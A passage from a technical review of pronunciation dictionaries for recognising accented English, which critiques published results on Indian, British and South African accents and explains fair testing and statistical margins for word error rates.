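| Original recogniser | 38.5% | 19.7% |
| Pronunciation variants | 26.8% | 15.7% |
| Acoustic model retrained on the accent | 17.0% | 11.9% |
| Both | 15.5% | 11.4% |

Pronunciation variants removed 11.7 points from the original recogniser's WER, but only 1.5 points after retraining on the accent and 0.5 after also adapting to the speaker. The Shanghai test showed the same pattern. The phone models did not account for neighbouring sounds. Triphones, which do, might have learned more of the variation and left even less for the variants to correct.

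Using MLLR to adapt the model to a whole accent group reduced the WER only to 32.1%. Adapting it to each speaker lowered the WER to 29.1%, the same 24% reduction as in the Shanghai test. People who share a first language can still differ a lot in how they pronounce English, so one set of shifts does not suit everyone.

### Replacing phones with letters

A dictionary of letters is an extreme test of how much the listed pronunciations matter. It lists "thin" as T-H-I-N and "knife" as K-N-I-F-E, so the acoustic model has to learn what each letter sounds like in context. Letter dictionaries used to perform worse than phone dictionaries in English. *From Senones to Chenones* (2019) reported the first hybrid recogniser in which letters consistently did better than phones.

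Chu, Combs and colleagues (2021), in *Accented Speech Recognition Inspired by Human Perception*, tried letters because second-language speakers often pronounce English words as they are spelled. They trained neural hybrid recognisers on 70 hours of speech in many accents and tested them on interviews with Holocaust survivors and other witnesses, most of whom had Central or Eastern European accents.

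| Dictionary | WER before adaptation | WER after adapting to 160 hours of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| Letters | 40.1% | 31.3% |
| Both | 38.0% | 30.1% |

Adaptation reduced the WER by about 8 to 9.5 points with every dictionary. Adding letter spellings to the phone dictionary reduced it by 1.5 points before adaptation but gave no benefit afterward. The tests used only 1.5 hours of interviews, which Chu and colleagues had also used to choose their training settings, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

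Initial training on many accents also lost its advantage. Before adaptation, the recogniser trained on 70 hours of varied accents had a WER 7.7 points lower than one trained on 100 hours of clearly read, mostly native English. After adaptation to the 160 hours, its WER was 0.9 points higher.

Neural acoustic models are adapted through further training, often called fine-tuning, rather than with MLLR's formula. Chu and colleagues found that updating only the middle layers of the network worked best. For a model first trained on 1,000 hours of audiobooks, this reduced the WER to 25.1%, compared with 27.4% for the usual method. Fine-tuning can also improve end-to-end recognisers. Haq and colleagues used it to reduce one model's WER from 18.2% to 16.1% and narrow the spread between British accent groups.

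Recent results on general English also show little difference between kinds of label. Rossenbach and colleagues compared phones with word pieces (short groups of letters) in two neural network designs:

| Training speech | Design | Phones | Word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | CTC | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| 250 hours | Monotonic transducer | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| 2,500 hours | CTC | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| 2,500 hours | Monotonic transducer | 9.2% | 8.8% |

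Phones were slightly better in one design with 250 hours of training and slightly worse in the other three comparisons. Rossenbach and colleagues consider the differences small enough that developers can still choose phones when they want to write their own dictionary entries.

Phone-based and letter-based dictionaries can also be useful together. In *Phonetic and Graphemic Systems for Multi-Genre Broadcast Transcription*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) combined recognisers that used the two kinds and found consistent improvements in every set-up they tried. Combining recognisers that make different errors can correct some of those errors, even if neither dictionary is better overall.

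The words a dictionary contains can matter more than how it labels them. When Rossenbach and colleagues restricted one of their word-piece recognisers to words in CMUdict, 1.85% of the test words were missing and the WER was 14.5%. Expanding the vocabulary from about 124,000 words to 216,000 reduced the missing words to 0.47% and the WER to 13.8%. Retraining cannot make up for a missing word in this kind of recogniser, which can output only the words on its list.

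## Testing whether a new dictionary helped

Jain et al. and Huang et al. each trained one recogniser with CMUdict and another with their own Indian English dictionary. Both found a lower word error rate (WER) with the new dictionary. Whether the dictionary caused the improvement depends on what else differed between each team's two recognisers.

### What to keep the same

A fair test changes only the pronunciations. It keeps the same training and test recordings, recipe for training the acoustic model, language model and word list. If the phone set changes, the acoustic model has to be retrained to learn the new phones.

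The other parts of a recogniser can affect WER as much as a dictionary does. Jain and colleagues ran their tests with Kaldi, a free toolkit for building hybrid recognisers. In *add rnnlm recipe for librispeech*, Povey and Li (2018) ran one Kaldi acoustic model on clean audiobooks with several language models, and the WER ranged from 3.40% to 3.85%.

The word list matters because the recogniser can output only words that are in both the dictionary and the language model, as Kaldi's *Data preparation* guide explains. If the new dictionary contains extra names or technical terms, it will correct some errors unrelated to accent. In Kamper and colleagues' South African test, each recovered word removed about 1.3 errors.

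Training the same recogniser twice gives slightly different results. In Kaldi's *some new tuning experiments on chain+swbd setup*, repeating a run on telephone conversations with nothing changed raised the WER by 0.1 to 0.4 points. A tester should therefore train several recognisers with each dictionary before trusting a difference of half a point.

Developers should also choose settings, such as the language model's weight, using separate development recordings. If they pick the settings that give the lowest WER on the test recordings, the results will look slightly too good, and the dictionary they tested with more settings will have an advantage.

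The test speakers should not appear in the training recordings, since the acoustic model may have learned their voices. Results should be reported separately for each accent group, because the same dictionary can help Hindi speakers and harm Tamil speakers. The test also needs a reference group, because recognition may become less accurate for them when the dictionary gives the same pronunciation to words they pronounce differently, such as "vine" and "wine".

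### The results for IE-CPS

Jain and colleagues trained on 280 hours of Indian speech that Speech Lab, IIT Madras had released for a competition. Volunteers reading newspaper text supplied 80 hours, and the other 200 came from computer science and electrical engineering lectures on NPTEL, an Indian online course platform. For comparison, Jain and colleagues also trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, most of them read by Americans.

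The experiments used three acoustic models: an older Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a simple neural network (DNN), and a time-delay neural network (TDNN), which takes in a longer stretch of sound.

| Speech | Acoustic model | WER with CMUdict | WER with IE-CPS | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, read | GMM | 10.64% | 6.52% | −4.12 | −39% |
| Indian, read | DNN | 8.25% | 4.89% | −3.36 | −41% |
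| Indian, read | TDNN | 6.67% | 3.76% | −2.91 | −44% |
| Indian, lectures | GMM | 12.45% | 8.12% | −4.33 | −35% |
| Indian, lectures | DNN | 10.97% | 6.48% | −4.49 | −41% |
| Indian, lectures | TDNN | 8.85% | 4.90% | −3.95 | −45% |
| LibriSpeech | GMM | 7.02% | 16.72% | +9.70 | +138% |
| LibriSpeech | DNN | 4.90% | 15.85% | +10.95 | +223% |
| LibriSpeech | TDNN | 4.43% | 13.08% | +8.65 | +195% |

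The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 3.95%, which is the best model's fall in percentage points on lectures, from 8.85% to 4.90%. The other two models had larger falls. Huang and colleagues' abstract reports a relative reduction of 15.63%, which is 3.48 points. IE-CPS had the larger improvement on either measure, but someone comparing the two abstracts would think that Huang and colleagues' dictionary worked four times as well.

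### Why the changes are surprisingly large

The Indian test contains 22 hours of speech, and IE-CPS did much better in all six comparisons, so a lucky choice of test sentences can't explain the result. The recognisers must have differed in some systematic way, but the pronunciations seem unlikely to have had such a large effect.

IE-CPS merely renames 32 of CMUdict's 39 phones, and renaming has no effect when developers train the acoustic model from scratch. The two mergers (V with W, and AA with AO) and the two splits (of Z and ZH) would therefore have had to remove 45% of all errors in the lectures. Many of those errors must have come from technical terms, hesitations and poor sound. Merging AA and AO should also have caused new errors, by giving pairs such as "far" and "for" the same pronunciation.

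The relative improvement also grew with better acoustic models. But a better acoustic model usually leaves less for the dictionary to correct, as Wester found with the Dutch train-timetable service.

The LibriSpeech results are even stranger. The best model's WER roughly tripled with IE-CPS, although IE-CPS keeps most of CMUdict's distinctions. Kamper and colleagues' South African recogniser lost only half a point when they retrained it with an American dictionary. Chu and colleagues lost 0.6 to 1.3 points when they replaced phones with letters, a far more drastic change. Jain and colleagues take the increase on LibriSpeech as further evidence of how much Indian and American English differ. But retraining should have let the model learn American sounds under the Indian labels, so a mistake in the set-up is at least as likely.

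### Possible explanations

CMUdict marks stress on vowels, unlike IE-CPS, and this difference is worth checking. Kaldi's example for newspaper speech treats UW, UW0, UW1 and UW2 as four separate phones. Four versions of each of the 15 vowels, plus 24 consonants, make 84 phones. If the CMUdict recogniser kept the stress marks, it had to divide the same recordings among about twice as many labels as the IE-CPS recogniser. This would be a bigger disadvantage with 280 hours of speech than with 960, which fits the direction of the results.

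Stress marks usually have only a small effect. Shmyrev (2010) found in *Phoneset with stress* that they improved accuracy, but the improvement was visible only on a large test set. In *Lexical Stress Modeling for Improved Speech Recognition of Spontaneous Telephone Speech*, Wang and Seneff added a separate stress score to a recogniser and reduced the WER from 10.9% to 10.3%. They got almost the same result when they put all vowels in a single class, so the gain probably did not come from distinguishing stressed vowels from unstressed ones.

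The extra pronunciations could explain part of the increase on LibriSpeech. Splitting Z gives a second pronunciation to "is", "was", "has" and many other common words, and Jain and colleagues do not report assigning probabilities to these variants. Unweighted variants raised WER by 5 points in a test by Lu and colleagues, but that test added four predicted pronunciations to each word, some of them very poor. The variants from splitting Z should also have caused errors on Indian speech, unless many of the speakers say "ij" for "is".

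A difference in the word lists could have a much larger effect. At Kamper and colleagues' rate of 1.3 errors per missing word, it could account for the whole improvement on lectures if the CMUdict recogniser lacked 3% more of the spoken words than the IE-CPS recogniser. Technical lectures contain many words that CMUdict might lack. Jain and colleagues do not give the size of either word list or the share of missing words, and Speech Lab, IIT Madras supplied its own dictionary with the recordings. To explain the LibriSpeech result in the same way, the IE-CPS recogniser would have had to lack nearly 7% more words, which seems too many for a conversion of CMUdict.

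The two recognisers may also have used different language models. Jain and colleagues state that they used the same language model in every test and trained it only on the transcripts of the recordings. But they also state that they used Kaldi's standard recipe for LibriSpeech, which downloads a ready-made language model. Kaldi's *Librispeech ASR model* (2020) has a WER of 3.76% with a large language model of this kind. The CMUdict result of 4.43% is fairly close, so that recogniser may have used the downloaded model too. If the IE-CPS recogniser did not, some of its extra errors were unrelated to pronunciation.

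Finally, there may have been a bug. Shmyrev needed five attempts to test stress marks properly. The first attempt used the wrong sound measurements, the second had too few groups of triphones, the third grouped them with the wrong list of questions, and the fourth had a problem with the dictionary's format. Any of these mistakes could affect one dictionary more than another.

### "This appointing"

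Jain and colleagues' example of a corrected error, "this appointing" for "its disappointing", does not explain the improvement either. Both dictionaries keep the two phrases equally distinct:

| Phrase | CMUdict | IE-CPS |
|---|---|---|
| its disappointing | IH T S, D IH S AH P OY N T IH NG | i tx s, dx i s a p oy n tx i ng |
| this appointing | DH IH S, AH P OY N T IH NG | d i s, a p oy n tx i ng |

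Every phone in the first column of pronunciations has exactly one counterpart in the second, so the change only renames the phones. To make the error, the recogniser had to confuse D with DH and also skip the three phones of "its", perhaps because the speaker ran the words together. IE-CPS has no rule for dropped sounds, so it matches that pronunciation no better than CMUdict does.

### Unknown speakers

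Jain and colleagues report that the speech covers many regions and accents, but the recordings came without speaker labels, so readers can't check this or find out whether the dictionary helped some groups more than others. It is also unclear whether any of the test lecturers appear in the training recordings, whereas LibriSpeech has no speakers in both its training and test sets.

The test set may not have been entirely new to the researchers either. Speech Lab, IIT Madras released a development set and an evaluation set, each with 6 hours of read speech and 5 hours of lectures. Jain and colleagues' test set has 12 hours of read speech and 10 of lectures, which suggests that they combined the two. If they also used the development recordings to choose settings, the test would favour whichever dictionary they had tuned more carefully.

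A WER of 4.90% is very low for Indian lectures. On *NPTEL2020 Indian English Speech Dataset*, a different selection of NPTEL lectures, Microsoft's recogniser had a WER of 20% in 2021, and Google's had 49% in 2020. The figures are not directly comparable, because those systems had not trained on the same collection of lectures and the transcripts may follow different conventions. But the difference is large enough to justify checking whether any lecturers appear in both the training and test sets.

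Researchers can report results for each group when the recordings come with information about the speakers. *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates Across Thousands* (2023) used about 9,800 NPTEL lectures with this information and found that the accuracy of YouTube's captions and OpenAI's Whisper varied with the lecturer's gender, native region, age and speaking speed, and with the subject of the lecture.

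### What a replication should vary

A replication could build up from CMUdict to IE-CPS one change at a time:

| Dictionary | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| CMUdict with stress marks | Starting point |
| CMUdict without stress marks | Effect of stress marks |
| The same, with every phone renamed | Nothing should change; a large difference means there is a bug |
| V and W merged | Effect of this merger alone |
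| AA and AO merged | Effect of this merger alone |
| Extra pronunciations for Z and ZH | Effect of the variants, with and without probabilities |
| Full IE-CPS | Combined effect |

All the versions need the same words and the same language model. The renamed dictionary is the most useful check and takes almost no work to make. If its WER differs by several points from that of the version it copies, the other comparisons are of little use until someone finds the reason.

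The replication should also use recordings with known speakers. Jain and colleagues' acoustic models adapt to each speaker's voice, so their results may depend on how the software grouped the recordings, which had no speaker labels. When speakers are unknown, Kaldi's documentation recommends treating each utterance as if it came from a different speaker, and warns against treating them all as if they came from the same one.

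Ideally, a second team would repeat the work with different software and recordings, as Shmyrev suggests, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Fifty clips of Indian English

Huang and colleagues tested their dictionary on 50 clips of spontaneous Indian English, containing 1,148 words. The WER was 22.30% with CMUdict (about 256 errors) and 18.82% with the new dictionary (about 216 errors).

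Contrary to Jain and colleagues' description, the recogniser was trained on about 120 hours of broadcast speech, not just on speech from the ten Delhi speakers who supplied the rules. Its language model was trained on roughly a gigabyte of text from Indian websites.

The test is fairer than the paper's wording suggests. Huang and colleagues write that the two systems had the same acoustic model and language model, but the acoustic models can't have been identical, because the new dictionary has phones that CMUdict lacks, such as the sound between V and W. They presumably mean that both acoustic models had the same design and training recordings.

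The dictionary also makes more real changes than IE-CPS, such as turning many Zs into S. These changes could plausibly reduce errors even after retraining, so a 16% reduction is easier to believe than the 45% for IE-CPS. The main problem is the size of the test.

If every word were an independent trial, and the two recognisers made their errors independently, the 95% margin around the difference would be

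1.96 × √((0.223 × 0.777 + 0.188 × 0.812) / 1,148) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

This gives an interval from about 0.2 to 6.8 points, which barely excludes zero. But both assumptions are wrong, and one makes the margin too wide while the other makes it too narrow.

The recognisers heard the same clips, so they made many of the same errors. In one clip, both wrote "has in" for "have been", and only the CMUdict recogniser wrote "shove" for "show". The shared errors tell us nothing about which dictionary is better. What matters is how often just one of the recognisers was wrong. If b words were wrong only with CMUdict and c only with the new dictionary, the margin is about

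1.96 × √(b + c) / n

where n is the number of words. We know that b − c is about 40, but Huang and colleagues do not report b and c. If they were 60 and 20, the margin would be 1.5 points. If they were 140 and 100, it would be 2.6 points.

Errors also come in clusters, which makes the margin wider. One mumbled phrase can cause three or four errors, and a speaker with an unusual accent can cause dozens. The usual correction multiplies the margin by

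√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of words per cluster, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a cluster. The clips average 23 words, so m is 23. Even a small ρ of 0.05 would widen the margin 1.45 times, from 2.6 points to 3.8, and the interval would then include zero. If several clips came from the same person, the true margin would be wider still.

### Comparing the dictionaries speaker by speaker

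A paired test by speaker deals with both problems. The tester works out each speaker's WER with both dictionaries, subtracts one from the other, and treats each speaker's difference as a single observation. Here are five invented speakers:

| Speaker | Old dictionary | New dictionary | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| B | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| C | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
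| D | 18% | 18% | 0 points |
| E | 17% | 15% | 2 points |
| Average | 22.0% | 18.6% | 3.4 points |

The margin is t × s / √n, where n is the number of speakers and s is the standard deviation of their improvements, here 3.1 points. With only five speakers, t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the margin is 3.9 points and the improvement could be anywhere from −0.5 to 7.3 points. Treating the two columns as if they came from different people would widen the margin to 6.2 points, because speakers differ from one another much more than the dictionaries do. With 20 speakers and the same spread of improvements, the margin would fall to 1.5 points.

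This test also shows who benefits. In the example, speaker A accounts for nearly half of the total improvement, which might mean the dictionary suits one regional accent particularly well. Huang and colleagues labelled the speakers in their 120 hours of recordings, so they could probably have set aside enough speakers for this kind of test. They do not report how many people speak in the 50 clips, or whether any of those people also appear in the training recordings.

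Larger paired tests can detect quite small improvements. Wang and Seneff compared their two recognisers on 3,028 utterances from a telephone weather service. Using a matched-pairs test, which compares errors on the same segments of speech, they found that a reduction of only 0.6 points was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The test does not show how consistently different callers benefited, because it compares results by segment and not by speaker.

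### Neither study measured an accent gap

Neither study tested a reference group under the same conditions as its Indian speakers. Jain and colleagues' LibriSpeech results are not a suitable comparison because they come from separate recognisers with more than three times as much training speech, different texts and different recording conditions. Subtracting the LibriSpeech WER from the lecture WER gives 4.4 points with CMUdict and −8.2 points with IE-CPS. Treating these differences as accent gaps would lead to the false conclusion that IE-CPS had reversed the bias.

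Huang and colleagues did not test either of their own recognisers on American speakers. The closest they come to reporting an accent gap is a result they cite from another system, which was trained on 11,940 hours of American speech without a pronunciation dictionary. Its word error rate was 7.94% for spontaneous American and Canadian speech and 22.89% for Indian English, a difference of about 15 percentage points.

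Measuring the effect on the gap takes four WERs, one for each dictionary with each group. Suppose a developer trains two recognisers on the same mixture of Indian and American speech, one with each dictionary, and gets these invented results:

| Dictionary | Indian speakers | American speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMUdict | 14% | 8% | 6 points |
| Indian English dictionary | 12% | 9% | 3 points |

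The gap has halved, but a third of the reduction comes from the recognizer making more errors on the Americans' speech. If the product lets users choose a dictionary, the Americans can keep CMUdict, which leaves a gap of 4 points. The test should therefore try both dictionaries on everyone, and also measure the gap when each group uses the dictionary it would get in practice.

Suitable recordings already exist, because the Indian speakers in Indic TIMIT (SPIRE Lab, IISc, 2019) read the same sentences as the Americans in TIMIT. The tester would have to keep both the test speakers and the test sentences out of the training material. Otherwise the recogniser would have been trained on other people reading the test sentences.

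The Indian and American recordings used different equipment, so the gap would not measure accent alone. The change in the gap after switching dictionaries would be more reliable, because each group's recordings stay the same.

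## Adapting the dictionary to regional varieties

A developer can write one adapted dictionary for a whole country, one for each region or one for each speaker. A narrower dictionary can match its users more closely with fewer pronunciations per word, so fewer of its words sound alike. But the developer has less speech to derive each set of rules from, and the recogniser needs a way to select the right dictionary.

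| Dictionary for | What the developer needs | How the recogniser can select it |
|---|---|---|
| A country | Rules that most speakers share | The user's language setting, such as "English (India)" |
| A region | Rules and test recordings for every region | Ask the user, or identify the accent from a recording |
| A speaker | A list of possible accent features, and some speech with known words from each user | Forced alignment of the user's own speech |

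### Shared and regional traits in India

IE-CPS is a national dictionary, and its rules cover only changes that its developers considered common to most of India. *An Investigation of Indian Native Language Phonemic Influences on L2 English Pronunciations* examines how much these rules leave out by comparing the sounds of 18 Indian languages with the English of their speakers. It found 70 different sounds across the languages. Only nine occur in all 18, and only two of those nine are vowels.

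The traits that most of the languages share, such as the retroflex T and D, match the main rules of IE-CPS. Other traits belong to one language or a group of them. Jain and colleagues mention some of these as changes that a regional version of IE-CPS might need. Applied to particular words, the regional tendencies would work like this:

| First language | Tendency | Word | IE-CPS | Regional version |
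|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | The vowel of "cut" becomes that of "caught" | cut | k a tx | k ou tx |
| Malayalam | No puff of breath after consonants | thin | th i n | t i n |
| Hindi | An extra vowel between consonants | film | f i l m | f i l a m |
| Tamil | Consonants between vowels become voiced | locker | l ou k er | l ou g er |

Tamil speakers may not keep "locker" and "logger" apart because English uses voicing to distinguish K from G, while in Tamil a consonant's position in the word determines whether it is voiced. The Bengali rule creates a similar problem. IE-CPS already writes both "cot" and "caught" as k ou tx, and the rule would give "cut" the same transcription.

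How much these changes help depends on whether each region also gets its own acoustic model. If a developer trains one from scratch on Malayalam speakers alone, changing th to t only renames the phone, because no other English phone in IE-CPS uses the label t. Triphones trained on Tamil speakers could also learn that a K between vowels sounds like G. With one acoustic model for all of India, regional labels could keep these sounds separate. The Hindi rule could help in either case, because it adds a phone that the standard entry lacks.

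However, the evidence for that rule is mixed. Jain and colleagues describe frequent vowel insertion by Hindi speakers, but in the 18-language comparison, speakers inserted vowels inconsistently, and the results did not confirm an influence from their first languages. Adding a weighted variant pronunciation of "film" would therefore be safer than replacing the existing one.

A speaker's first language is an unreliable guide to their English pronunciation in other cases too. Pal and colleagues found that speakers rarely put a Y or V sound before a vowel at the start of an English word. Telugu and Kannada speakers sometimes do this in their own languages, which would explain the textbook claim that Indians say "yevery" for "every". The comparison attributes the replacement of Z with S to southern languages, especially Tamil and Telugu, but Pal and colleagues found it among speakers of Hindi,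 Telugu and Bengali. Hindi and Bengali are not southern languages, so a developer who put the rule only in a southern dictionary would miss many of the people who need it.

### Where the national dictionary fits worst

Speakers of Mog and Dimasa, two Tibeto-Burman languages of north-east India, have the most distinctive accents in the comparison. Dimasa has 21 distinct sounds and Mog has 36, while the other 16 languages have 37 to 56. Both languages also have stricter rules about which sounds can occur together. Speakers with fewer sounds in their first language may merge English sounds that other Indians distinguish.

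This casts doubt on Jain and colleagues' earlier suggestion that developers could use IE-CPS for the north-east without further linguistic expertise. The researchers named Bodo, Meitei and Mizo among the languages there, and all three are Tibeto-Burman.

Drawing boundaries between regional dictionaries would be difficult. Indic TIMIT, the collection of recordings used in the comparison, groups Mog and Dimasa speakers with Bengali and Nepali speakers. Assamese is related to Bengali but has acquired some traits from neighbouring Tibeto-Burman languages. A dictionary for "eastern India" would therefore have to cover several quite different accents. Konkani is spoken on the west coast but distinguishes long and short vowels, as the southern languages do.

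*An Investigation of Indian Native Language Phonemic Influences on L2 English Pronunciations* calls a common mapping such as IE-CPS less effective for specific regional accents, and recommends a larger dictionary with the sounds of every regional variety. The linguistic differences make this judgement plausible, but the paper contains no recognition test. Such a dictionary would also make words easier to confuse. For example, the Bengali pronunciation of "cut" would compete with "cot" even when the speaker came from Chennai.

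Jain and colleagues (2021) reported that tuning IE-CPS to Bengali or Malayalam accents improved recognition of those accents in a preliminary analysis. They gave no error rates, number of speakers or description of the test, so the claim is weak evidence. *Leveraging Phonological Information for Indian Language Speech Systems* (Jain, 2022) presents the dictionary and the profile of the 18 languages as a foundation for further work.

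Indic TIMIT could support only a small test because it has four or five speakers for each first language. That may be enough to notice a pronunciation trait, but it is too few to measure a modest change in word error rate (WER). A developer would need perhaps 20 test speakers per region, plus several hours of speech from other speakers to train each regional acoustic model.

### One master dictionary for many British accents

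Developers can generate regional British dictionaries from a single source. In *Unisyn Lexicon Release, version 1.3*, the Centre for Speech Technology Research (CSTR) at the University of Edinburgh describes its master dictionary and the programs that convert it into various British, American, Australian and New Zealand accents. King names Sue Fitt as the dictionary's author in *Unisyn Lexicon Re-release from CSTR*. The licence allows only non-commercial use, so a company could not build the dictionary into a product under it.

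Unisyn's entries use "keysymbols" instead of ordinary phones. Each keysymbol stands for a sound that changes from accent to accent in the same way across a group of words. "Bath" and "path" share a keysymbol for their vowel, and "trap" has a different one. A rule for Leeds gives the "bath" group a short vowel, and a rule for southern England gives it a long one. CMUdict uses the same vowel for "bath" and "trap".

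The programs apply rules at four levels: country, region, town and speaker. A setting at a lower level overrides the one above it. *The Keyword Lexicon* (Van Bael and King, 2003) gives the example of dropping the H in "hot". The rule is off for northern England as a whole, on for Newcastle, and off for one Newcastle speaker who keeps the H. The programs can therefore produce a national, regional or personal version from the same master dictionary.

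### Regional dictionaries compared with one large one

Van Bael and King tested Unisyn on people with various British accents reading sentences from the Wall Street Journal. They kept the recordings and language model the same and changed only the dictionaries. Their baseline was BEEP, an ordinary British dictionary that gives some words several pronunciations.

| Dictionary used in training | Dictionary used in the test | WER |
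|---|---|---|
| BEEP | BEEP | 31.4% |
| Eight Unisyn accents merged | Eight Unisyn accents merged | 32.5% |
| Eight Unisyn accents merged | One for the speaker's accent | 39.7% |
| One for each accent group | One for the speaker's accent | 32.5% |

Switching to regional dictionaries after training raised the WER by 7.2 points. Kamper and colleagues got a similar result when they put a South African dictionary into an American recogniser without retraining it. When Van Bael and King also used regional dictionaries in training, the WER returned to 32.5%, no better than with the merged dictionary. That figure is probably slightly too low, because they chose the recogniser's settings using the test recordings.

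The conditions were not ideal for regional dictionaries. Unisyn's accents required 83 phones, compared with 46 for BEEP, so each phone had fewer training examples. Van Bael and King also grouped the training speakers roughly, by where they came from, whereas two expert listeners classified the test speakers. More careful grouping might have helped, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer a regional dictionary to one with many variants.

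In a larger comparison, *Speech Recognition of South African English Accents* (Kamper, 2012) tested a combined dictionary against separate ones for Afrikaans, Black, Cape Flats, White and Indian South African English. The separate dictionaries had between 1.09 and 1.33 pronunciations per word. The combined dictionary had 2.10 and gave better recognition, although it also had fewer missing words.

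Kamper filled the gaps in each separate dictionary, first by borrowing pronunciations from the most similar accents and then by predicting them from spelling. The merged dictionary still did best. Accent groups are rarely uniform, so some speakers may have used pronunciations listed only in another group's dictionary. Kamper also describes a German study by Beringer and colleagues, in which 12 dialect dictionaries produced no significant improvement over one standard dictionary.

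Humphries and colleagues reduced errors with a dictionary of northern English pronunciations, but they had trained their acoustic model only on southern speakers. Van Bael and King, like Kamper, used training recordings that included a range of accents.

### Building a dictionary for each speaker

Tjalve and Huckvale built a dictionary for each speaker from the accent features that person used, instead of relying on regional dictionaries. Six features that can each be on or off give 64 possible dictionaries.

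Their method has four steps:

1. The user provides 25 sentences with known words. Forced alignment selects the best-fitting pronunciation of each word from a large dictionary in which every accented pronunciation carries a label for its features.
2. A program counts how often each feature occurs in the selected pronunciations.
3. The program keeps the features that occur at least four times and applies them to the whole vocabulary to create a personal dictionary, which Tjalve and Huckvale call an idiodictionary.
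4. The recogniser uses this dictionary for everything else the user says.

The table lists the six features, with invented counts for someone who grew up in Leeds and moved to London:

| Feature | Example | Count | In the personal dictionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R pronounced after a vowel | "four" ends in R | 0 | No |
| Northern "cup" vowel | "cup" has the vowel of "put" | 9 | Yes |
| Tapped T | "better" has a quick, D-like sound | 2 | No |
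| Short "bath" vowel | "bath" has the vowel of "trap" | 1 | No |
| Steady vowel | "Wales" has no glide | 5 | Yes |
| Dropped H | "have" sounds like "'ave" | 4 | Yes |

The speaker's dictionary now has the northern vowel in "cup", "butter" and every similar word, including words that don't appear in the 25 sentences. Because it drops the standard pronunciations of those words, it avoids much of the confusion that extra variants cause. It also makes use of the speaker's consistency, unlike a shared dictionary with a probability for each pronunciation.

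The threshold guards against features that appear only because of a slip or an alignment error. Tjalve and Huckvale found that including every detected feature made recognition worse. But a fixed count does not account for how often a feature could have occurred. H begins many common words, so four dropped Hs might be a small share of the total. Three short vowels in three "bath" words would be consistent evidence but fall below the threshold. A minimum proportion would reflect this difference better. Tjalve and Huckvale planned to replace the yes-or-no decision with probabilities, which they expected to help borderline speakers.

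### The test on 158 speakers

Tjalve and Huckvale tested their method on the Accents of the British Isles (ABI) corpus. *Acoustic model selection using limited data for accent robust speech recognition* (Najafian, Safavi and colleagues, 2014) describes the corpus as recordings of 285 people reading the same texts. Most are lifelong residents of 13 places in Britain and Ireland, including Hull, Glasgow and Belfast. The rest are speakers of standard southern English chosen by a phonetician.

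In the test, 158 of these speakers, covering all 14 accents, each spoke 100 commands. An acoustic model trained on 247 other people scored the sounds. The recogniser chose between whole phrases, so Tjalve and Huckvale report the sentence error rate, the percentage of commands it got wrong, instead of the WER.

| Dictionary | Sentence error rate |
|---|---|
| Received Pronunciation for everyone | 28.23% |
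| Best of five regional dictionaries for each speaker | 25.82% |
| One built for each speaker | 22.66% |

The regional dictionaries came from Unisyn and covered Received Pronunciation and the accents of northern England, Scotland, Ireland and Wales. The personal dictionaries reduced errors by 20% compared with the single dictionary and by 12% compared with the regional ones, and no speaker's results got worse.

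Over 15,800 commands, adapting the dictionary led to about 880 fewer errors than using the single dictionary. Most speakers ended up with only standard pronunciations, so the gain probably came mainly from the others, fewer than 79 people whose accents differed most from the standard. If so, they averaged at least 11 fewer errors per 100 commands, which would be a large benefit.

These figures are probably too favourable to both kinds of adapted dictionary. Tjalve and Huckvale chose the regional dictionaries by running the whole test five times and keeping each speaker's best score. A real product could not do this, because it would not know the correct answers in advance. Keeping the best score also inflates the results by chance. If all five dictionaries suited a speaker equally well, and the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five would still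 be about 2.3 points better than average, close to the 2.4 points gained in the test.

For the personal dictionaries, Tjalve and Huckvale chose the six features and the four-occurrence threshold partly because these settings worked best on the test data. This is a milder problem, since the same settings applied to all 158 speakers, but new speakers would probably benefit less. A fair test would fix the features and threshold first, then try them on people whose recordings were not used to choose them.

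The acoustic model was also not adapted to each speaker. Tjalve and Huckvale expected that adapting both the dictionary and the acoustic model would work better still. They may well be right, but in the Shanghai test the dictionary helped much less once the acoustic model had adapted to the speaker.

Personal dictionaries, like regional ones, can list only phones that the acoustic model has learned. Tjalve (2007), in *Accent Features and Idiodictionaries*, points out that accents differ in which sounds they have as well as in which words use them. Tjalve borrowed models of suitable sounds from other languages and found that they improved recognition of an unfamiliar accent. Borrowed models could also help with vowels that fall between two English phones, as some Appalachian English vowels do.

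### Choosing an acoustic model by accent

A recogniser can also keep one dictionary and choose an acoustic model to suit the speaker. Najafian and colleagues tested this on the ABI corpus, using BEEP as the dictionary throughout. Their standard acoustic model had a WER of 8.7% for standard southern English and 59% for Glasgow. They adapted it to each accent using about half an hour of speech from other people who shared the test speaker's accent and gender.

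| Acoustic model | Speech needed from the user | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 26.0% |
| Adapted to the user's true accent | None, if the accent is known | 14.7% |
| Adapted to the accent identified by software | 43 seconds | 14.8% |
| Adapted to the nine most similar speakers | 43 seconds | 15.6% |
| Adapted to the user | 48 seconds | 15.9% |
| Adapted to the user | 221 seconds | 12.3% |

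Adapting the model to the true accent removed 60% of the errors for Glasgow, but only 4% for standard southern English and for Cornwall. Najafian and colleagues also adapted the model to standard southern speakers from the ABI corpus, to check that the improvement was not just due to the corpus's texts and recording conditions. That raised the average word error rate to 28.7%, so the other models' improvement must have come mainly from learning the accents.

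None of this required a new pronunciation. Najafian and colleagues expected a complete solution to also adapt the dictionary, but did not test how much this would help.

The accent identifier compares a speaker's vowels with one another. For example, the speaker's vowel in "bath" may be closer to their vowel in "cat" or to the one in "cart". These comparisons depend less on the pitch and quality of the voice than comparisons between people do. The program calculates 5,253 distances between vowels from a known passage and finds the accent with the most similar pattern. It misidentified the accents of about 5% of speakers.

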